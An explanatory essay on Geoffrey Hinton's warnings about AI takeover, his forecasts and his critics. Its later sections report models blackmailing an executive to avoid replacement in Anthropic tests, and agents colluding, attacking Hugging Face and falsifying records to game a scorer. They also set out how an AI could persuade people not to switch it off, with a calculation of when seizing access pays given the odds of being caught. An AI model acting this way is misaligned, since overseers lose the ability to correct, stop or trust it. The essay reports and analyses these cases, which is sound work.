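# Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about superintelligence and loss of control

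## Who Geoffrey Hinton is and how he came to warn about AI

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist, born in London in 1947, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. He spent much of his career at the University of Toronto, worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Since the spring of 2023, he has publicly warned that AI may become more intelligent than people and take control from them.

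A superintelligence is an AI that is much better than people at almost every intellectual task. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A superintelligence would not necessarily lead to loss of control, since people might keep the power to switch it off, but Hinton worries that nobody knows how to make sure they do.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a program made of simple, connected units. It learns by changing the strengths of the connections. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) on Hinton's Nobel Prize, the units are loosely modelled on brain cells and the connections on synapses. The program stores the strength of each connection as a number called a weight, and everything the network has learned is in these weights.

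To see how the learning works, suppose a very small network has an input, one middle unit and an output, connected in a line by two weights. The input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3. Each connection multiplies the value passing along it by its weight, so the middle unit has the value 2 and the output is 6. If the right answer was 5, the output is 1 too high, and both weights contribute to the error. A small change in the first weight changes the output by three times as much, because the second weight multiplies it by 3, while a small change in the second weight changes the output by only twice as much. The first weight therefore gets the bigger correction. Lowering the first weight from 2 to 1.85 and the second from 3 to 2.9 reduces the output to about 5.37.

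Backpropagation works out these corrections in a network of any size. It starts with the error at the output and goes backwards, layer by layer, finding how each weight should change to reduce that error. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), a New Yorker profile of Hinton, compares this to a jury that has reached a wrong verdict. The jurors most at fault work out who misinformed them, those people do the same, and everyone afterwards listens a little less to bad sources. After enough rounds on enough examples, the network gives good answers. But no programmer chose the weights, and it is hard to tell what they mean by looking at them, so people cannot simply read off what a trained network will do.

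A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Hinton built a tiny forerunner in 1985. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, it converted each word into a pattern of active features and learned how those features should interact to predict the features of the next word. It stored no sentences but could correctly complete some it had never seen. Hinton told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that older autocomplete programs instead kept a table of how often phrases occur, and offered "chips" after "fish and" because the table contained "fish and chips".

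Hinton argues that a system cannot predict the next word very well unless it understands the words before it. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky reject this, and Hinton has been arguing with them for years. The dispute matters to his warning because anyone who thinks a chatbot merely recombines phrases has little reason to expect it to outwit people.

### Why people listen to him

When Hinton arrived at the University of Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, nearly everyone there thought neural networks were a waste of time. Three years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not do some very simple tasks, such as telling whether two inputs are the same. Many researchers took this as a proof against neural networks in general. In an oral history interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton recalled having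 shouting matches with his supervisor and repeatedly promising him that he would switch to the standard approach if he had no success within six months. He received his PhD in 1978.

In 1986 he published a three-page paper in *Nature* with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams that showed backpropagation could train networks with several layers. They had not invented the method, which a few researchers had explored since the 1960s. For years it produced only modest results, because computers were slow and large collections of labelled data were scarce. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, an eight-layer network that was far better than earlier programs at recognising objects in photographs. Many researchers then moved to neural networks. Google bought the three men's start-up for $44 million, and Sutskever later became chief scientist of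 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. His Nobel Prize, shared with the physicist John Hopfield, recognised work including the Boltzmann machine, an earlier kind of network he developed with Terrence Sejnowski. He expected the Nobel to help with his warnings because it "will make people take me more seriously", as he said in the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows*.

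It probably has, though the prizes are for building neural networks, not for predicting their effects on the world. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told Rothman that he was not scared of AI and thought it would be fairly easy to give such systems goals that match ours. Hinton's career shows that he understands the technology and was right about neural networks when most of his colleagues were wrong, but his argument about control needs separate support.

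### What he said before 2023

Hinton made few earlier remarks about the dangers of AI. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the film's murderous AI was a neural network, because it made the technology look promising. When Martin Ford interviewed him for a 2018 book and asked about AI's risks, Hinton talked about military uses and the manipulation of voters. *An excerpt from Martin Ford's excellent Architects of Intelligence* (2019) quotes the passage on voters.

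*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) is a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had argued that a superintelligent machine could cause human extinction. Near the end, Bostrom and Hinton meet at a Royal Society conference in London. Hinton says that he expects AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he is in the camp that is hopeless. Bostrom, who had complained earlier that day about people who think the problem is hopeless, asks what he means. Hinton answers that political systems will use AI to terrorise people.

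Bostrom asks Hinton why, in that case, he does the research. Hinton says he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth the prospect of discovery is "too sweet".

A few minutes later Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but that otherwise less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

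This is only a fragment of a conversation, but it contains the central claim of Hinton's later warning. He made the same argument in May 2023 in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the *Spectator* (Lazarus, 2023), again with the mother and baby as the only exception, so his view on control had not changed.

The most visible change was in Hinton's predicted date. His estimate of "no sooner than 2070" had put AI at least 55 years away. In March 2023 he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, a range that still reached past 2070. He now thought it might take 20 years or less, and he would no longer rule out five. He sometimes referred to "AI" and sometimes to machines smarter than people, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, most of the shift seems to have come shortly before that interview.

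Hinton revised the date because he had changed his mind about brains. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than the networks that imitated them. He gave up that belief when he came to think that digital networks have a decisive advantage, chiefly because identical copies can share what they learn. He had also been shocked that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. While he thought brains were superior, he could believe that machines would one day be uncontrollable and still not worry much about it. He admitted to Lazarus that he had "kind of ignored" the threat to human existence. In a 2025 podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the networks of 20 or 30 years before were so primitive that worrying about their becoming smarter than people would have seemed silly.

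In 2023 Hinton largely changed his mind about timing, because he had changed his mind about which kind of intelligence is better. His position is therefore more consistent than the word "conversion" suggests. His dates call for caution, though, since an estimate that can fall by decades in a short time was never very firm. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Hinton, then 78, expected AI to surpass human intelligence within his lifetime, which would be well before 2070.

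### Leaving Google

Hinton became a public critic of AI within about five weeks. On 25 March 2023 CBS published an interview in which Brook Silva-Braga asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Hinton laughed, put the chance somewhere between naught and 100 percent, and added that it was "not inconceivable". News articles repeated those two words, often without their context. *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supplied that context. Just before the question, Hinton had been saying that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons at once if he had them. Straight after it, he said he was worried by a political system in which everybody needs to be sensible. The post concluded that Hinton seemed more concerned about misuse than about an AI escaping its makers' control, which was a fair reading of that interview.

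He left Google at the end of April, and on 1 May the *New York Times* published an interview about his departure. Much of it, too, concerned misuse. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reports that he spoke of "bad actors", jobs, and fake material that would leave ordinary people unable to know what was true. He also said that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Two days later, at an MIT Technology Review conference, he focused on AI takeover. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes him there as saying that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

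By his own account, Hinton was going to leave Google anyway and chose when to do it, though many reports said he resigned in order to speak out, or even in protest. He gave Lazarus three reasons: at 75 he found the technical work harder, his praise of Google would be more credible from outside, and people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves. A year later he told the Edinburgh interviewers that he had left because he was old and had used the opportunity to warn about AI. He told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his exit so that he could talk freely to the *Times*. These accounts differ in emphasis but are consistent with each other.

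Hinton also did not accuse Google of anything. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that when some readers took the *Times* interview as criticism of the company, he wrote on Twitter that it had "acted very responsibly". The same article mentions a Bloomberg investigation, published the month before, in which many Google employees described ethical lapses in the company's AI work. Hinton's defence was that Google had chatbots for quite a long time and held them back while it led the field. Once Microsoft had OpenAI's technology, he told Lazarus, Google had no choice but to release its own. His defence is generous to Google, but it has a bleak implication for the industry, which is that a company will act on its good intentions only while it is ahead of its competitors.

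The reports on regret conflict more sharply. According to the headline of Prakash's article for *Fortune*, Hinton regrets his life's work, and he told the *Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would otherwise have done it. That same week he told Lazarus that he didn't really have regrets, and he repeated this in several later interviews. A distinction he drew in talking to Zhao resolves most of the conflict. He feels no guilty regret, which he defines as regret for doing something you knew was wrong at the time. He would make the same choices again with the same knowledge, and he thinks that his absence would have delayed AI by a week or two. But he is troubled by how fast AI is now advancing.

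Hinton told Lazarus that until very recently the benefits had looked certain and the risks distant and uncertain. This part of his defence is open to question, because in 2015 he expected governments to terrorise people with AI and said he carried on for the pleasure of discovery.

### Misuse, job losses and takeover

Hinton warns about several dangers that are easy to confuse. One is misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI. His examples in his Nobel banquet speech of December 2024, printed in full in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*, were mass surveillance, phishing attacks, new viruses and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. Another danger is job losses, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Fortune (2023) described them as his biggest worry in October 2023, because capable AI systems might put a whole class of people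 out of work.

Takeover is the danger that AI systems themselves end up in control, whatever their makers intended. In his Nobel speech, Hinton distinguished it from short-term risks and called it a longer-term existential threat. Takeover and misuse can overlap, since an army might build an autonomous weapon and then fail to control it. But they give governments different motives. A state may gain from its own surveillance or weapons, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for every state. Hinton told the MIT Technology Review conference that countries ought therefore to be able to cooperate against it.

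Hinton told Zhao that misuse is more urgent than takeover. He has concentrated on takeover because, as he told the Edinburgh interviewers, people already recognised the other threats, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. Takeover is also the danger he and LeCun disagree about, and the rest of his argument concerns only that.

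## Why and when Hinton expects digital intelligence to surpass human intelligence

Hinton changed his mind about brains because he came to believe that digital networks can share what they learn in a way that brains cannot, and that large language models already understand what they read. He reached the first conclusion while trying to make AI more like a brain.

### Mortal computation

An ordinary computer stores each weight as a number in its memory. During his last years at Google, Hinton worked on chips that would instead represent each weight physically, by how easily current flows through a particular connection. He told Rothman that such analog hardware could cut an AI system's power use from a megawatt to thirty watts.

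Much of the energy saving would come from analog chips doing their calculations where the weights are stored. A digital machine keeps moving the weights between its memory and its processor, and *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) puts the energy used to move data at nearly 100 times the energy used for the arithmetic done on it.

The drawback is that no two analog chips are exactly alike. Each learns weights that suit its own quirks and would be useless on any other chip, so when a chip fails, everything it has learned is lost. Hinton calls this mortal computation. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, traces the term to a 2022 paper by Hinton and defines it more formally. A computation is immortal if it can be built from a standard set of operations that a whole class of machines can perform; otherwise it is mortal. Ordinary software is immortal because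 any computer with the right instruction set can run it. As Kleiner admits, this defines mortal computation only by what it is not.

Brains are mortal too. Nobody can copy the connection strengths in one person's head into another's, and they would not work there anyway.

Hinton compared digital and analog computing in a lecture in Cambridge in May 2023. According to the abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but they can run exactly the same network on many different machines. They can also use backpropagation, which works much better in large networks than any learning method yet found for analog hardware. Backpropagation needs an accurate model of the calculation it is correcting, which isn't available for an analog chip whose exact properties are unknown. Hinton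 had hoped to build a thirty-watt analog computer, but he concluded, with some regret, that energy-hungry digital computers were probably better at acquiring knowledge.

### How copies share what they learn

Suppose there are n copies of a network, all with the same weights, w. Each copy reads different text and uses backpropagation to work out how it would like to change its weights. Call that change Δw. The copies then send each other their changes, take the average, and all apply it:

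w becomes w + (1/n)ΣΔw

For example, suppose two copies have a weight set to 2.0. Training on a medical textbook would raise it by 0.3 in the first copy, and training on a legal textbook would lower it by 0.1 in the second. The average change is +0.1, so both copies set the weight to 2.1. They are identical again and can repeat the process with new text, and each has learned something from a book it wasn't trained on. Hinton calls this process "very democratic" in CEOInterviews' interview clip *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

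In the abstract of a later lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton imagines thousands of copies of a network reading thousands of datasets, and says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He is right that sharing lets a network learn from a lot of text quickly, but it doesn't help the network learn more from the same text. If each copy makes one simple correction before they all share, the average is the same correction that a single network would have made after reading all the text itself.

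Networks with different weights cannot share knowledge in this way, because a given weight in one has no counterpart in the other. Instead, one has to imitate the other's outputs, which is called distillation. Hinton developed distillation to transfer knowledge from a large network to one small enough for a phone. The large network gives the small one the probability of every plausible answer, as well as the best answer. Talking to Rothman, he compared this to an art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian but has aspects that are quite like a Raphael, which teaches a student more than the name alone.

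Human teaching is a poorer version of the same thing. The teacher produces a sentence and the student's brain adjusts to become more likely to produce something similar, but the student rarely finds out what else the teacher considered saying.

Copies of a digital network can share far more information at once than people can. A sentence carries about 100 bits, according to notes on one of Hinton's lectures, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*. Copies of a network with a trillion weights exchange around a trillion bits each time they share, as much as ten billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need nearly 1,600 years to say that many.

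This calculation greatly overstates how much knowledge the copies pass on. A copy that has read one page may send out a trillion bits of weight changes, but those changes cannot contain more information about the world than the page did. Most of the changes are tiny, and many repeat what other copies have found. A sentence can also have a larger effect than its 100 bits suggest, because the listener already knows so much. "The bridge is closed" can make a driver replan a whole journey. In the abstract published by the University of Bristol, Hinton estimates that digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people do, which is thousands of times less than the raw figures imply. Even a much smaller advantage would matter, because ten thousand copies could each take a different degree and all learn what the others had learned, which people cannot do.

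### Whether language models understand

Hinton's argument about sharing weights also depends on his claim that nobody can predict the next word really well without understanding the text. If chatbots only recombine phrases, sharing weights just spreads those phrases faster. He does not deny that a chatbot is a kind of autocomplete, but he thinks people who call it that haven't considered what very good autocomplete would require.

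His favourite evidence comes from conversations with chatbots. In 2023 Fox News asked him for an interview, and he considered replying, "Fox News is an oxy moron." He asked ChatGPT to explain the joke, and it answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

He also gave GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, a riddle, which he repeated on camera for CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants to know what to do so that every room is white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. The answer also included a warning that if he painted the yellow rooms white,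 the colour might be off once the yellow faded, which he said he hadn't thought of.

A table of common phrases could not produce these answers, so "just autocomplete" is a bad description of GPT-4. But Hinton chose both examples himself, and the model needed a hint to get the second half of the joke, so they don't show how far its understanding went. The dispute is also partly about words. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* quotes a student who had argued with Hinton about whether ChatGPT understands. After Hinton's talk in Toronto in October 2023, the student said that it depends on the definition of "understanding".

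When critics point out that chatbots invent facts, Hinton often replies that people do too. He told Rothman about John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who testified about Watergate conversations without knowing that tapes of them existed. Dean got many details wrong and mixed up who had said what, but the gist was right. Hinton thinks human memory always rebuilds events rather than replaying them. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes invented facts as proof that chatbots lack understanding, though the inventions still make chatbots less reliable.

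Hinton also told CBS that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections in 2023, while the human brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more than any person. He inferred that they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the chatbots were trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a brain also uses its connections to see, walk and recognise faces. The comparison shows that a network can store many facts compactly, which is different from learning well.

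Hinton also believes that chatbots may have subjective experience. Kleiner's paper gives some reason to doubt that any digital machine could, but Hinton's warning depends only on his claim about chatbots' abilities.

### Objections and the results of 2026

People learn from far less data than language models do. Yann LeCun told Rothman in 2023 that any teenager can learn to drive in twenty hours and any cat can jump across furniture to reach a high shelf. He said no AI system came close to doing either, except self-driving cars that took hundreds of engineers to build. He thought this kind of physical intuition would be the big challenge of the next decade.

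One of Hinton's own calculations helps explain the gap. In a conversation published by AIhub, he estimated that a person's eyes fix on something about ten billion times in a lifetime. The brain has 100 trillion connections, or about 10,000 for each of those glances. A language model with a trillion weights and ten trillion words of training text has ten words for each weight. Brains therefore have far more connections than language models and far less experience. The brain may well have the better method for learning from a few examples, which fits LeCun's view better than it fits what Hinton told CBS.

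In Toronto, Hinton said that networks would learn more once their training included video, and much faster if they could handle physical objects. More recently, he has argued that they can improve without much new data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports his explanation that a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another. At least one of the beliefs must be wrong, so the model has something to correct. Hinton compares this to the Go program AlphaGo, which began by imitating expert players and far surpassed them once it generated its own games to learn from.

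The comparison works best in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof just as it can check the result of a game of Go. Settling a question about a disease usually requires an experiment. A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which belief to give up.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, rejects Hinton's account entirely. He wrote in response that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts what real beings would say. In Lichtenberg's summary, Marcus argues that language models memorise the internet rather than building a model of the world through experience, as people do.

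Ororbia and Friston doubt digital AI for a different reason. They argue that general intelligence may need mortal computation, partly because it would save energy and partly because they think minds are shaped by having a body and having to keep it alive. High energy use would make digital intelligence expensive but not impossible, and companies have so far been willing to pay. The argument about bodies is harder to dismiss. If it is right, we should expect machines without bodies to stop improving at some point.

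AI systems are still making progress in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude could not have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one before. Marcus may be right about consciousness, but memorising the internet does not adequately explain what these systems do.

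The proof is less of an answer to LeCun, whose examples were cars and cats. It is also the kind of success Hinton's argument makes most likely, since a machine can check its own answers in mathematics. But to be hard to control, a superintelligence would need to plan, persuade, and outperform people at technical work; it would not need a cat's agility. Outperforming people at technical work no longer looks out of reach.

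### His dates

Hinton has given many estimates of when AI will overtake people, not all of the same thing. His accounts of his earlier views also differ. In March 2023 he said he used to think it would take 20 to 50 years. *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者*, a Chinese essay by 立平坐看云起 (2026) on his change of mind, gives the old estimate as 30 to 50 years and the new one as 5 to 20. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* page, on a talk he gave in February 2024, says he had once thought superintelligence could take up to a century. He had probably never worked out a date carefully, because it did not seem to matter.

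His later estimates are shorter. In 2025 he told CBS that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities, could arrive in ten years or less, and that progress had been even faster than he expected, as Nolan reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. The estimate went from "5 to 20" years to "ten or less" partly because the earlier one was for superintelligence, which is more advanced than artificial general intelligence.

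At a conference in New York in late May 2026, Hinton predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. He thought matching Einstein might take up to twenty years. Lichtenberg writes that news had come that same morning that an AI had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply to it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed less than six months later. It does not quite fulfil the prediction, because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Hinton's estimate of ten years now looks too cautious on this subject.

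By the autumn he sounded more urgent. *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), summarises an interview of 6 October in which he said there may be only a year or two left to prepare regulation and safety measures. This is a deadline for governments, not a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive, though he based it on the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. He had seen a small example of this when he discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and reported the results within minutes. The work would once have taken him a week, though he still had to choose the problem and decide what the results meant.

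In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, also reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who shared the stage with him, warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Hinton did not give that figure as his own.

### The radiologist prediction

Hinton's best-known forecast was wrong. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, although it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, found the argument compelling at the time. A contributor to The New Republic who works in radiology knew at least a few people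 who chose other careers because of such predictions.

Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number working in the United States has grown by about 10 percent since the prediction and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Their caseload rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools have made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. The big public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

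In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in his prediction about radiologists and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to Stempniak in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. He now expects doctors and AI to interpret most scans together.

Hinton's prediction was fairly accurate for image analysis alone. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that AI tools interpret some images as well as trained radiologists and sometimes better, which is close to the ten-year version of his claim. But radiologists can still contribute when AI is better on average. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave the magazine a hypothetical example in which an AI finds 95 percent of the nodules in a set of lung scans and radiologists find 90 percent. The radiologists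 will still catch some that the AI misses, because people and machines make different mistakes.

Hinton's correction is also a little generous to himself. His advice to stop training radiologists was about a whole profession, so it would have been bad advice even if he had been exactly right about the images. He went straight from what a machine could do to what hospitals would do with it, and left out insurers, the law and the rest of a doctor's work.

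This mistake damages his claim about superintelligence less than critics sometimes suggest, because the claim is mainly about what machines will be able to do. It is a better reason to distrust his dates and the confidence with which he states them. In 2015 he expected AI no sooner than 2070, which now looks far too late. His 2016 prediction about radiologists, which he called obvious, was much too early.

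## Why Hinton expects a superintelligence to take control, and whether it could be made to care

A machine could be far more intelligent than people and still do only what they ask of it. Hinton's reason for expecting otherwise is an argument about goals:

1. An agent, which is an AI system that takes actions by itself over many steps to complete a task, has to form subgoals to be useful.
2. More control helps with almost any goal.
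3. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal too.
4. A system much smarter than people could persuade them not to switch it off.
5. So people keep control only if the system never wants to take it.

Nick Bostrom published an earlier and longer version of Hinton's argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that machines with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same few intermediate ones, such as surviving and gathering resources, and he called this instrumental convergence. He also argued that a machine's intelligence hardly limits what its goals can be.

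### From a harmless goal to taking control

A subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps to achieve the goal somebody gave it. Hinton's usual example is a trip from Switzerland to North America, which requires getting to an airport first. An agent that arranges the trip must be able to work that out for itself. In July 2025 he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that such an agent will also realise that more power would help it to achieve its other goals (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). It will also try to survive, since it can't finish anything after somebody has turned it off.

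Hinton's qualification, "other things being equal", matters because taking control usually carries a risk. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of finishing its task with the access people gave it and a 95 percent chance if it takes more, but people stop it whenever they catch it doing so. Taking more access then improves its chance of finishing only if the chance of being caught is below about 16 percent. A clumsy agent that would be caught more often than that has reason to behave well, but a more capable agent with the same goal, caught only 5 percent of the time, would take the access. Good behaviour in today's systems is therefore weak evidence about how later ones will behave. But an agent that could finish 99.9 percent of its tasks with the access it was given would have almost nothing to gain from taking more, however capable it was.

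One of Hinton's examples is an AI with the goal of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In an interview reported in August 2026 by 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿警告：AI可能会自己推导目标，这很可怕* (2026), he said the AI would work out that the best method was to eliminate people. Seven weeks later, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he told the *Atlantic* that he now thought a moderately intelligent agent would reach that conclusion. A "really smart" one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that they probably didn't intend to be killed to achieve it.

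This concession removes the simplest version of the danger, in which a machine takes a badly worded request too literally. If misunderstanding were the only problem, AI would become safer as it became smarter, and the most dangerous period would come before superintelligence.

But a machine can know what people meant without caring about it, as a tax lawyer can understand the purpose of a law and still look for a loophole. Hinton told the *Atlantic* that more intelligence might make us safer if an AI's main concern were our well-being, but that at present its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has. He also said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, though a system so much smarter than us would often take control because "that's the way to get stuff done". With his correction, the carbon dioxide example supports a warning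 about loss of control better than one about extinction. A machine that respects the purpose of its task has no reason to kill anybody, but it may well stop consulting people because they are slow.

### The off switch

In July 2025, a podcast host asked Hinton whether people couldn't just turn AI off at the wall. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he calls this "the obvious sensible question" and says that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had suggested a big button. Hinton expects a superintelligence to tell whoever is in charge of the button what terrible things will happen if they press it. As an example of how much talk can do, he says Donald Trump managed to invade the US Capitol without going there. He thought AI systems were already about as persuasive as people, and in 2023 he had told the television programme *60 Minutes* that they would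 learn manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli (Fortune, 2024).

The people with the off button could refuse to talk to the machine. Hinton also worries that it might interfere with the button itself, since by then it would probably be allocating work to data centres. He doesn't mention that the machine might not need to lie. If hospitals and power grids depend on it, turning it off really will cause terrible things to happen.

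Hinton concludes that people cannot rely on keeping a superintelligence too weak to harm them. "It'll have the ability, it mustn't want to," he told One Decision.

### Whether machines would want to dominate

Yann LeCun thinks wanting to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* reports a series of tweets in which LeCun described humans as hardwired for dominance or submission. Machines have no such evolutionary history. LeCun also pointed out that political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are. Thompson told Hinton that LeCun had said the day before that engineers would have to design bad intentions into an AI.

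Hinton answered that an agent only has to recognize that power is useful to seek control, even if it has no drive to dominate. He began to say that language models would acquire a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them."

This answers LeCun's point about evolution. The point about advisers is harder to dismiss, because intelligent subordinates often do what their superiors want for years. But advisers are only slightly smarter than the people they serve, they need their salaries, and other advisers are watching them. None of this would restrain a system much smarter than everyone around it.

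Competition could also shape AI the way evolution shaped people. Puresource News reports that in New York in 2026 Hinton compared competition between AI companies to evolution and warned that it could produce beings that are not benevolent. Competition between the AIs themselves would work the same way. If several systems compete for computing power, the ones that try hardest to get it will end up with the most, and can use it to run more copies of themselves. After enough rounds, most of the surviving systems would seek power, even if nobody had designed them to. LeCun agrees that people came to want dominance this way, so it would be hard for him to object. But this requires systems that can vary, compete and multiply without people choosing which to keep, and for now companies still make that choice.

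### Blackmail in tests and a real break-in

In 2025 Hinton's main evidence was that an AI had resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes the case, which comes from tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model handled email for a fictional firm and could learn from the messages that the firm was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In one version, 12 of the 16 models blackmailed the executive in more than half of the runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of them. Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed the executive only after the researchers made a small addition to its instructions.

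The researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives, for instance by implying that honest arguments had already failed. They found that models generally preferred ethical methods when any were available. At the time, they knew of no such case outside a test, and in a 2026 follow-up Anthropic still called its results early warning signs, not real-world incidents. The tests therefore show what models can do when other options are closed off, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

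Hinton told Thompson that nobody had trained the model to blackmail anyone, and that it wanted to stay on because it had goals to achieve. One of Anthropic's results does not fit this explanation well. Some models behaved harmfully even when the researchers gave them no particular goal and described the replacement as a better model with the same priorities. An agent that valued survival only as a means to its goals would have had no reason to object to being replaced, because its successor would do the work better.

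Imitation may be a better explanation. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic traces the behaviour partly to fiction in the training text about deceptive AI systems determined to survive. Hinton half suggested this when he told Thompson that the model had learned the tactic by absorbing a lot of internet text. Imitation would be just as dangerous for the executive in the email, but better training text might prevent it. No choice of text would stop a competent agent from working out that survival is useful.

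The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, happened outside any simulation. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

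Hinton told the *Atlantic* that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had conspired to deceive human researchers. According to the investigators, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Hinton is still partly right, because the agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, and people read those records too.

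OpenAI's own report points to the same motive. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22 percent. She describes the episode as an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its trainers never intended.

This is good evidence that agents form subgoals nobody gave them. No one had told these agents to contact each other or break into another company, but both were steps towards a passing score. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and joined in anyway. We would expect this if understanding people's intentions is different from caring about them, and it makes Hinton's correction to the carbon dioxide example less reassuring.

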